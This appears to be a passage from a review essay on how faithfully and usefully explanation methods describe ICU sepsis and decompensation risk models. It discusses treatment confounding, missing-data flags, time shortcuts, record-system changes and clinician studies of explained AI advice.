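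A simple model would lower the patient's risk, perhaps from 40% to 25%, and a faithful explanation would attribute the fall to the recovery in blood pressure. This would mislead anyone who did not know that staff had started a vasopressor. A more flexible network might learn that such a quick recovery usually follows a vasopressor, and raise the risk instead. Its explanation would show a healthier blood pressure increasing the predicted risk of death. A doctor would probably call that implausible, even though this model's estimate is closer to the truth.

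Agreement with medical knowledge is an unreliable guide to judging an explanation when the data omit treatments. In the case studies by Kim and colleagues, falling blood pressure raised the risk of death, which makes sense for an untreated patient. To check cases where the pressure rises, a researcher could use the full MIMIC-III database, which records drugs, to find the hours when staff started or increased a vasopressor. This isn't possible with the public PhysioNet files.

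Huang and colleagues built *MIMIC-Sepsis* partly to fill this gap. It covers 35,239 ICU patients from MIMIC-IV who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. The data run in four-hour steps from 24 hours before suspected infection to 72 hours after it. Alongside vital signs and laboratory results, the dataset records mechanical ventilation, antibiotics, fluid volumes, and vasopressor doses in norepinephrine equivalents.

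The benchmark has four tasks. Two of them, predicting death in hospital and length of stay, require one prediction per patient from six hours of data. In the other two, a model repeatedly uses the previous six hours of data to predict whether the patient will need vasopressors or go into septic shock within the next 24 hours. Huang and colleagues trained each model with and without the treatment variables. The table gives the AUPRC for three of the tasks.

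| Task | Model | Without treatments | With treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for vasopressors | LSTM | 0.635 | 0.870 |
| Need for vasopressors | Transformer | 0.687 | 0.903 |
| Septic shock | LSTM | 0.501 | 0.580 |
| Septic shock | Transformer | 0.672 | 0.705 |
| Death in hospital | LSTM | 0.487 | 0.507 |
| Death in hospital | Transformer | 0.560 | 0.550 |

The large gains are less impressive because the treatment data overlap with what the labels measure. A patient who is already on a vasopressor will often still need it an hour later. If the test includes such patients, a model can predict the need for the drug largely from the current dose. The definition of septic shock requires vasopressors and at least two liters of fluid, so the treatment columns contain part of that label too. Treatments made little difference in predicting death in hospital, whose label does not include treatment.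 Huang and colleagues suggest that six hours may be too short for the effects of treatment to appear.

The added columns can make explanations more useful even where they don't improve accuracy. An explanation of the 11:00 score could now show norepinephrine adding 20 points and the higher blood pressure subtracting 15, so a doctor could see that the better reading depends on a drug. But the doctor could again misread the drug as harmful. In *MIMIC-Sepsis*, patients who received vasopressors or antibiotics died more often, and Huang and colleagues warn that this is probably because those patients were sicker to begin with.

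*MIMIC-Sepsis* cannot replace the PhysioNet task because it contains only patients with sepsis, so it cannot be used to test whether a model predicts onset. It also defines infection differently, requiring either antibiotics or a positive culture. Only 66.3% of its patients received antibiotics, so about a third would probably not count as septic under the challenge's rule.

### Can a flawed label still give a fair test?

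Researchers who use these tasks to compare explanation methods have a good defense, which is that the ICU records only need to provide realistic inputs and a trained network to explain. The formula for the removal scores in *Delta-XAI* uses only the model's output before and after each replacement, not the label. Even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels would respond to some measurements more than others, and an explanation of it could be right or wrong.

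Testing whether an explanation is faithful to one particular network does not require labels, but the DeltaSHAP paper also reports how much removing the top-ranked measurements changes AUROC and AUPRC, which do depend on them. The benchmark counts a rescued patient as a negative, so removing the measurement that raised the model's risk score for that patient makes the model appear more accurate. Small differences between methods on these scores, such as FIT's narrow lead over DeltaSHAP, may therefore reflect the labels as much as the explanations.

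The label also affects the network that the methods have to explain. Kim and colleagues trained a network to predict death within 24 hours, and its risk score rarely changed much from one hour to the next. A network trained on the redefined label, which has ten times the share of positives, might change its score much more often and respond to different variables. The ranking of methods in *Delta-XAI* varied with the type of network and the gap between predictions, so it could vary with the label too. The method that best explains a model of death within 24 hours may not be the one that best explains a model of organ failure.

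The known flaws in the labels could make a useful test. MIMIC-III contains enough information to label the same patients in more than one way, for instance by dating sepsis from the suspicion of infection or from the SOFA rise. Researchers could train the same network on each set of labels and show clinicians explanations from both models without identifying them. If the clinicians could tell which model had learned to predict doctors' orders, the explanations would have revealed a flaw that no removal test can detect.

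## How missing values, record systems and shortcuts shape explanations

Every attribution falls on a cell of the hourly grid, but instead of new measurements, many cells hold copies of old results, preset values, counts of hours or markers of whether staff ran a test. A model can use all of these to predict death or sepsis, so a faithful explanation may describe how the hospital keeps its records as much as how the patient is doing.

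### How much of the grid staff measured

Most laboratory columns in the sepsis data have about one measured value a day. The data have one row per hour, so about 96% of a typical column is empty or filled in by the research group. If all 26 laboratory columns followed that pattern, the average row would have about one new laboratory result. The average row has about seven measurements, so the other six would be vital signs.

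*Sepsis Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Using Ensemble of XGboost Models* (Zabihi, Kiranyaz and Gabbouj, 2019), the third-placed challenge entry, used values only from columns with less than 70% of their entries missing. The 13 columns it kept include none of the 26 laboratory columns.

For decompensation, Harutyunyan and colleagues report about 31 million events over 3.43 million labelled hours, or roughly nine events per hour for 17 variables. If each cell represents one variable in one hour, at most about half of the cells can hold a real measurement. The true share is lower, because several readings of one variable in the same hour fill only one cell.

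The benchmark appears this complete mainly because it keeps few laboratory tests. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) took 181 laboratory and vital-sign items from MIMIC-III and found more than 90% of the hourly entries missing. After they merged items that measure the same thing into 68 groups, 78% were still missing.

An evaluator can check how much of an explanation rests on real data by calculating, for the newest hour,

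M = Σ |attribution| over measured cells / Σ |attribution| over all cells.

An explanation that spread its attributions at random would have an M of about the share of cells that staff measured, which is 0.2 for sepsis and up to 0.5 for decompensation. An M of 0.4 would be twice the chance level on sepsis but possibly below it on decompensation. An explanation with a low M can still be faithful, because a model can respond to a copied value, as in the earlier example where SWING attributed a rise to a forward-filled reading. But a doctor could find little of that explanation in the latest entries.

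A simpler check is to score only newly measured values, but this changes how much each patient counts. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class. An evaluator who keeps only hours with new results will probably oversample the sickest patients, so it makes sense to average within each patient before averaging across patients.

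### Why ordering a test predicts the outcome

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well the concern that leads a clinician to order a test can predict whether the patient will be alive three years after the study year. They examined 272 laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

For 233 of the tests (86%), whether a patient had the test was associated with survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients were more likely to die in 211 of these cases and less likely in the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups.

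Agniel and colleagues compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and any gap since the previous test. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. In 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Among patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m.

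The effect is probably smaller in intensive care, where everyone is ill and staff repeat many tests routinely. The Boston data included people visiting clinics, and whether a patient was in hospital explained part of the difference between night and day.

In *Utilizing Informative Missingness for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Singh, Oshiro and colleagues (2019) describe the entry that came fifth in the sepsis challenge. They gave boosted trees the last five hours of data, with flags showing whether each measurement was missing. They ranked the inputs by gain, which is the improvement from splitting on each one. Four of the top five inputs were flags, two for lactate and two for the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air. The other was an oxygen value, and no lactate value was among them.

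Yet the flags added little accuracy:

| Version of the model | AUROC | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour window | 0.8305 | 0.4074 |
| Gaps filled with averages | 0.8198 | 0.3969 |
| Gaps left empty, with flags | 0.8318 | 0.4225 |

These trees can distinguish empty cells from full ones, so the flags are mostly redundant. Filling the empty cells hides which values were missing, and the version that did this performed worst. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, although Singh and colleagues had expected the flags to raise the predicted risk before onset.

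Zabihi and colleagues gave their model no laboratory results, only the lengths of the runs of measured and missing hours in each laboratory column. For example, six hourly blood pressure entries of missing, 122, 98, missing, missing and 123 form four runs of lengths 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their feature selection consistently kept 102 of the 162 run-length features. An explanation of this model could therefore attribute a high risk to frequent lactate tests but not to a high lactate result.

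In *Exploring the Effects of Missingness and Imputation*, another study of early sepsis prediction, the best model was an LSTM with flags, with an AUROC of 0.839. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019) made one prediction per patient, 48 hours after admission, and tested it on the older MIMIC-III records. Adding flags to one of its models raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.830 for death and from 0.708 to 0.715 for kidney injury. A flag can therefore rank high in an explanation even when the model would do almost as well without it.

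The natural check is to train a second model on the missingness flags alone. If it performs nearly as well as the full model, an explanation that lists only abnormal values is suspect.

### The value, the flag or neither

Which input receives the attribution depends on which columns the model is given. In a hypothetical model, ordering a lactate test raises the predicted risk by 12 percentage points, and a higher result adds another 10. The table shows how attributions could differ for a second model trained only on forward-filled values.

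| New lactate result | Model with values and flags | Model with values only |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last one | flag +12, value 0 | no change to explain |
| Higher than the last one | flag +12, value +10 | value +22 |

When a test result repeats the last one, the second model receives the same input as if nobody had run the test. When the result is higher, the change also shows that a doctor ordered a test, so the value's attribution combines the effect of the higher result with the effect of the order.

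Kim and colleagues omit the flags from their decompensation data, and apparently from their 40 sepsis columns too, so their explanations cannot separate a test result from the decision to order the test. A network can still partly recover the testing pattern, because forward-filled values repeat exactly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges this problem in a model whose missing values were filled in by a separate network, and reports control analyses that measure how much the testing pattern contributes.

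Even when a model has flags, some methods cannot attribute any of its score to the absence of a test. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero always gives a flag of 0 an attribution of zero. If a model predicts a lower risk for patients whose doctors have not ordered lactate for a day, that effect is already in the baseline score and never appears in the explanation.

An evaluator can separate the two effects by removing the test in two ways. The first restores the old value and sets the flag to 0, as if nobody had ordered the test. The second restores only the old value. For the higher lactate in the table, the risk falls by 22 points with the first method and 10 with the second, so the order accounts for 12 points. A removal test that replaces values but ignores flags measures only the 10-point drop.

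Developers can also address the problem during training. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, predicted when patients would start vasopressors. Features that recorded how recently staff had taken each measurement improved accuracy at the original hospital. The models also transferred better to new data if the researchers included these features in training and discarded them at validation. Presumably the features absorbed the effect of local testing habits, which the model would otherwise have attributed to the measured values. An evaluator could similarly hold every flag constant and check whether the explanation still ranks the same values first.

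### The clock as an input

Elapsed time predicts sepsis, and it is an input in both tasks as Kim and colleagues use them. Singh and colleagues found that challenge patients without sepsis stayed in the ICU an average of 37 hours, and almost all stayed less than 60. Patients with sepsis stayed an average of about 60 hours. Sepsis is therefore more common among patients who are still there at hour 70, and a model can raise the risk score for that reason alone.

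The way the files end may strengthen the link between the hour count and the label. Singh and colleagues count 27,916 positive hours among 2,932 septic patients, an average of 9.5 each. Up to six of those hours come before onset, so the average record continues for only a few hours afterwards. Patients who have just developed sepsis would rarely leave intensive care so soon. The organizers probably cut these records short, although Reyna and colleagues mention cuts only at ICU discharge and after two weeks. If so, the link depends partly on how the organizers built the files, and a hospital using the model would not reproduce it.

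Several sepsis models rely on elapsed time. In the unofficial challenge entry that outscored the winner, hours since ICU admission had the largest average Shapley value among 168 inputs. The gap between hospital and ICU admission came second, but like age, it doesn't change during a stay. Zabihi and colleagues cite an earlier network in which ICU length of stay was among the most relevant inputs. Their own model's top ten features included the total number of hours with a temperature reading, which also grows during the stay.

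These rankings concern the score, so they don't show how much of a change comes from the clock. An invented model gives a sense of scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (terms for the measurements) + 0.02 × hours since admission.

If a patient's risk is 10% and no measurement changes, one more hour raises it by 0.18 percentage points and 24 more hours raise it by 5.2 points, to 15.2%. The hourly rise is small, but SWING's 50 top-ranked values together moved the change in sepsis risk by only 0.31 points.

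An evaluator can measure the clock's part of a change from T1 to T2 by setting back the hour counts and leaving everything else alone:

Δ_clock = f(window at T2) − f(window at T2 with every hour count reduced by T2 − T1).

In the invented model, this gives the full 5.2 points for a quiet day. An ordinary removal test is less suitable because forward-filling the newest hour count gives two rows the same hour, which doesn't happen in real records.

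The other check is to retrain the model without the time column and compare its accuracy and explanations. This may not remove all information about elapsed time. An LSTM that processes the whole stay can count the rows, and a 48-hour window at hour 20 has 28 rows with no ICU data, which also indicate the hour. Nestor and colleagues gave their models three columns for each of 181 items: the value, a flag and the time since the last measurement. The third column rises every hour until staff repeat the measurement, so the model has 181 more columns with information about elapsed time. If a simple model can predict the hour of the stay from the remaining columns, elapsed time is still available to the main model.

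### Wrong units, first results and late reports

Suppose one of the errors left in the sepsis data is a temperature of 98.6°F entered in a Celsius column. The predicted risk jumps, then falls back an hour later. An explanation that attributes the jump to temperature is faithful, and it is useful because anyone can see that a body temperature of 98.6°C is impossible.

Other errors are harder to notice, such as a weight in pounds recorded as kilograms. An 81 kg patient would be recorded as weighing 179 kg, and a few patients really do weigh that much, so a simple limit on body weight might not catch the mistake. A check for weight that doubles within an hour would catch it. An evaluator can look for changes that are impossible in the time available, correct them and report how many of the large changes in risk disappear.

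The hourly grid can also alter correct readings. If a monitor records heart rates of 80, 82 and 140 within an hour, the decompensation code keeps 140, the sepsis data keep the median of 82, and Nestor and colleagues would use the mean, 101. An explanation could therefore list a fast heart rate in one version and omit it in another. Where the original readings are available, as in MIMIC-III, an evaluator can rebuild the grid with a different summary and check whether the same measurements still rank highest.

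Each laboratory result has at least two timestamps, one for when staff took the blood and one for when the laboratory reported the result. If a nurse takes blood at 09:50 and the result arrives at 10:40, a file that uses the first timestamp gives the model the result at 10:00. The 10:00 explanation may then list a number that nobody at the bedside had seen. Delaying every laboratory result by an hour or two and repeating the test would show how much the explanations depend on this timing.

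A patient's first result for a test needs separate treatment because it replaces a preset value rather than an earlier measurement. The average sepsis record covers 38 to 39 hours, so a daily test produces about 1.6 results per stay, and as many as six in ten results could be the patient's first in the ICU. When a first creatinine result replaces the training average that Yèche and colleagues would have inserted, the attribution measures the distance from an average patient, and the patient's kidneys may not have changed. An evaluator can score first results separately from repeat results, or change the preset value and see whether the ranking changes.

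### One hospital, two record systems

When Beth Israel Deaconess changed record systems in 2008, almost every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and became item 220045 in MetaVision. If a model treated each item as a separate column, its old heart-rate column would be empty from then on.

MIMIC-III does not include the real dates, so Nestor and colleagues obtained special permission to use the year of each stay. They predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data, training on all earlier years and testing on the next. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one, for models using the original items and for models using the 68 merged groups. A random forest averages many decision trees, and GRU-D is a recurrent network designed for missing data.

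| Model | Original items | Merged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The usual practice of mixing all years hides much of this. With the original items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years and an average of 0.76 when they tested it on future years.

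The decompensation benchmark also merges equivalent items, so it should avoid the worst of the problem. But merging doesn't correct for changes in how often staff record measurements. In 2004, for example, staff began recording one blood-pressure item much more often. Such a change alters the flags and the number of measurements even if patients are no different, so an explanation could attribute risk to a new charting habit.

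Nestor and colleagues point out that anyone can identify a patient's record system from the data, even though the dates are hidden. An evaluator can therefore divide the test patients by record system, match them on predicted risk and compare the average attribution to each column. A large difference in the attribution to a flag would suggest that the model has learned something about the software or the charting rules. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* tested accuracy separately on CareVue records, and its model still did better than most of the alternatives, despite what the paper calls "poorer quality data". That result concerns only accuracy, so the explanations could still differ between the systems.

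### New hospitals and later years

Testing habits also differ between hospitals. Zabihi and colleagues believe a different pattern of missing values was the main reason their model failed in hospital C, but they concede that entries that didn't use missing values also did badly there.

The AUROCs of the two entries suggest a narrower problem:

| Entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabihi and colleagues | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.793 |
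| Singh and colleagues | 0.806 | 0.846 | 0.805 |

Both models relied on the pattern of measurements, and both ranked patient-hours in hospital C almost as well as in hospital A. Their utility scores in C were still below zero, which fits the earlier explanation that the alarm thresholds were wrong for that hospital.

Flags could cause this kind of shift. If a hospital tested lactate in every new patient, the order would no longer reflect a doctor's worry. The invented model above would add 12 points to everyone's risk, and each explanation would correctly attribute those points to the lactate flag. Although the hospital C data are hidden, an evaluator can train a model on hospital A, apply it to hospital B and look for flags that raise nearly every patient's risk.

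Testing habits also change within one hospital. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained sepsis models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. Each model made one prediction per patient, from 24 hours of data ending six hours before onset. The researchers could not obtain the commercial models from Epic and Dascena, so they built their own with similar inputs. The Epic-style inputs include laboratory results, drugs and diagnosis codes, while the Dascena-style inputs are six vital signs and age. The table gives the AUROCs.

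| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Epic-style | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Recurrent network, Dascena-style | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-style | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

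The Epic-style network performed barely better than guessing. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ICD-9 version of the international diagnosis codes to ICD-10. The network had learned only the old codes, so a patient with diabetes now looked like one without it. Removing the codes prevented most of the network's decline but made almost no difference to logistic regression's, so the codes cannot be the whole explanation.

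When Yang and colleagues mixed all the years together, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that the codes were a liability. Comparing each column's average attribution across periods might have revealed it, because the attributions to diabetes and other chronic diseases would have changed abruptly after the switch.

Neither of the two hourly tasks uses diagnosis codes, but the sepsis labels could be affected by another change that Yang and colleagues found. By 2017–2019, staff were taking fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average onset of sepsis had moved from hour 9 to hour 12. The onset time depends partly on those samples, so it could have shifted without any change in the disease. A model trained on the earlier patients might raise an alarm for the same fever at the same hour, with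 the same explanation, but under the later labels that alarm would come three hours earlier relative to onset.

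## What clinicians and hospital deployments add

A removal test can show that an explanation method finds the measurements a network responds to. A hospital would also want to know whether the explanations help staff treat patients. Evidence on this comes from case studies, experiments with clinicians and alerts already in use, but most of it concerns models that were not trained on these two tasks.

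### Examples that agree with medical knowledge

Kim and colleagues present four MIMIC-III examples in which SWING's attributions make medical sense. In two, a fall in systolic blood pressure raises the predicted risk of death; in the third, a fall in blood pH raises it; and in the fourth, a rise in oxygen saturation lowers it.

Kim and colleagues compared these patterns with published papers and did not ask clinicians to judge them. For blood pressure, they cite a report on a single patient whose right heart failed during plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood. For oxygen, they cite a trial of saturation targets in ventilated adults, which doesn't address what a rise in saturation means. These weak references matter little because most doctors would accept the patterns without them.

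The bigger problem is that an explanation can agree with medical knowledge without describing the model. A method that never consults the model could produce all four examples by picking the vital sign that changed most in the last hour and marking it as raising the risk if the change is bad by textbook standards. It would produce the same examples for a network with random weights. The examples therefore show that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

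The four examples are even weaker evidence because Kim and colleagues do not say how they chose them. If a method gave its top measurement a random sign, the sign would look right about half the time, so a search through 20 patients would turn up about ten good examples. A fairer check would draw patients at random, show clinicians every explanation and report the failures.

A method that tests badly can evidently still produce a heat map that looks right. Kim and colleagues also compare heat maps from all fifteen methods, and write that those of Dynamask and TimeX++ closely follow the fluctuations in the inputs, "reflecting their strong benchmark scores". But in the main removal test on decompensation, these two methods rank twelfth and thirteenth on CPD, and Dynamask has the worst CPP of all.

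Readers can also find medical sense in an explanation that reflects a data error. *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* (2025) explains one patient's sepsis score partly by a low average breathing rate of 3.667 breaths a minute over three hours, and describes the explanation as broadly in line with "clinical intuition". Sepsis usually makes patients breathe faster. The patient's latest rate was 11, and 3.667 is a third of that, which would be the average if the other two hours were recorded as zero. The same explanation lists a systolic pressure of 15 and a diastolic pressure of 75, although systolic pressure is by definition the higher one. The explanation may be faithful to the model, but the data are probably faulty.

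An implausible explanation can be more useful than a plausible one. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model, trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. An explanation that lists the visit exposes a shortcut that would fail if visiting habits changed. If explanations were judged on plausibility, this one would rank below an unfaithful explanation that listed low blood pressure instead.

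### Advice with and without an explanation

Experiments can measure what clinicians do with an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer and, depending on the case, saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation of which variables had mattered most. The AI had learned from data on 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III.

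The table gives the average shift in dose compared with doctors who had no advice.

| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (mcg/kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the doses significantly, but adding an explanation had no further effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 and doctors in training at 2.22. Doctors who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so asking doctors whether an explanation is useful does not show whether they use it. Several said the variables listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

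This experiment measured how much doctors' doses shifted, not whether the shift helped patients, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. An explanation could lead doctors to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often without changing the average shift.

Diagnoses can be checked against a right answer, so researchers can test whether explanations improve them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each viewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The AI rated how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive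 pulmonary disease. The explanation was a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on.

Some of the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Clinicians working without AI had an accuracy of about 73%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points. The figure for biased predictions with explanations comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

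| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

With the biased models, the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had not protected the clinicians. The heat maps were apparently faithful, since they showed the models relying on bone, but this did not help because many clinicians either missed the warning or did not know what it meant.

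Clinicians might notice a model's shortcuts more easily with hourly risk scores than with heat maps. If a list gives "hours since admission" as the main reason for an alarm, a clinician can see the suspicious input in words and question it. But other shortcuts in the two tasks, such as responding to the ordering of a lactate test, look medically sound whenever the result is high. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians were misled even though the evidence of bias was clearly visible.

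Other experiments fit the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a more favorable result, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades people to follow it improves their accuracy. A test of explanations has to include incorrect advice to show whether they help clinicians tell it from correct advice.

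### What clinicians' ratings can show

Brown, Oguss and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the decompensation task, described in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (July 2026). They trained an LSTM on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They then showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for five high-risk patients. The attributions used Integrated Gradients, with a typical patient as the baseline. The counterfactuals showed which readings would have to differ for the risk to fall below a threshold. The rules listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk high.

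Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five measurements they considered most important and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
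| Average changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, which is encouraging for methods like SWING that produce them. About three-quarters of participants wanted to see only the few most important measurements. That supports testing the top of a ranking, although the main removal test in *Delta-XAI* replaces 50 values, far more than the five a clinician might look at.

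The ratings do not show that the extra trust was deserved. The model flagged every patient in the study as high-risk, and the researchers chose and adjusted the cases so that clinicians would agree. An explanation that made false alarms equally convincing would have scored just as well. The changes to the ranking are a better measure because they record what clinicians did under the explanations' influence, but they do not show whether the explanations improved clinicians' decisions either.

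Clinicians may also disagree about whether an explanation is right. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which uses a language model to predict risk and write out its reasons, two clinicians rated 120 explanations for 30 patients. Their agreement was 0.61 on helpfulness and 0.11 on correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure is partly an artifact of the statistic, because one clinician gave 87.5% of the explanations the top score for correctness. Such uniform scores are also a problem in themselves because they cannot separate good explanations from bad ones.

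Faithfulness is even harder for clinicians to rate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) surveyed clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics on whether the system's explanations were "a faithful representation of its reasoning". A clinician who sees only the prediction and the explanation cannot know this, so the answer measures how convincing the explanation is. Removal tests therefore remain necessary despite their flaws.

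### A sepsis alert in San Diego

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the risk is above a threshold when a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert warns of severe sepsis and lists the model's "top reasons". The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately.

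The top reasons explain the current score, not what has changed since the last one. If lactate is on the list, the nurse has to check the chart to see whether the result is new.

Nurses took the alerts seriously. They said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without a response. Alerts were rare, at 1.65 per nurse per month, which probably helped. They were rare partly because COMPOSER makes no prediction for patients who are too unlike those in its training data. Even so, only about one alert in five was correct in earlier testing at the same threshold.

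The study compared the 705 days before the alerts began, which included 5,065 patients with sepsis, to the 145 days after, which included 1,152. It used a statistical model fitted to the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. The sepsis bundle in the table is a set of recommended steps, such as giving antibiotics within three hours.

| | Before | Forecast without alerts | Observed with alerts |
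|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Average change in SOFA score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that the alerts reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, and the rest of the estimate comes from a forecast that deaths would have risen without the alerts. That rise is plausible because the alert period ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

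The definition of sepsis may also have affected the result. To count as septic, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can lead staff to order both. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 after, a rise of 11%. If the alerts added milder cases to the septic group, its death rate would fall even if nobody received better care. In the extreme case, if all the extra patients survived and the others died at the old rate, the death rate would fall from 10.3% to 9.3%. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the median SOFA score was the same in both periods and winter may have brought more infections.

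Suppose that the alerts did save lives. The study still could not show whether the top reasons contributed, because no patient's nurse received an alert without them. The difference between the two periods combines several effects:

difference = effect of the warning + effect of the reasons + effect of training and feedback + effect of anything else that changed.

A before-and-after study measures only the combined effect of everything that changed. The hospital had also surveyed and trained its nurses, revised the alert in response to their comments, and added a way to message the doctor from within it. Any of these changes could have mattered more than the reasons given for the alert.

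The nurses' responses do not settle the question either. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the expected time to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses chose their answers after looking at the patient, and patients who were obviously infected would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

To isolate the effect of the explanation, a hospital would have to randomize alerts to appear with or without reasons. Deaths would be an impractical outcome for such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.5% to 8.5%, the standard formula gives

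n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.095 × 0.905 + 0.085 × 0.915) / 0.01² ≈ 12,800 patients in each group.

At 7.9 septic patients a day, the two San Diego departments would need almost nine years to get an answer. A trial could get one sooner by measuring how quickly staff treat true cases and how often they correctly dismiss false alarms.

Boussina and colleagues describe two randomized trials of sepsis alerts. In one, with 142 patients, a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays. In the other, a small trial of the Epic Sepsis Model, patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. Randomization accounts for seasonal differences, but comparing an alert with no alert does not test the explanation.

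Hospitals often introduce other changes with an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a system at Stanford that updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When the risk crosses a threshold, the system alerts the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. A better outcome could come from the meeting alone.

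Many alerts may not change patient care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey of 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians about 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the others said that an alert had changed care. If staff have already decided what to do, explaining the alert cannot improve that decision.

### The missing experiment

One search of arXiv and one of PubMed, an index of medical research, found no study with clinicians that tested explanations of hourly changes in risk. The searches may have missed a study that uses other terms, but reviews of related research suggest that such a study would be unusual. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found that 64 studies reported explanations, but few showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do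 or improve outcomes. Brown and colleagues write that none of the earlier studies with clinicians that compared types of explanation used measurements from more than one time.

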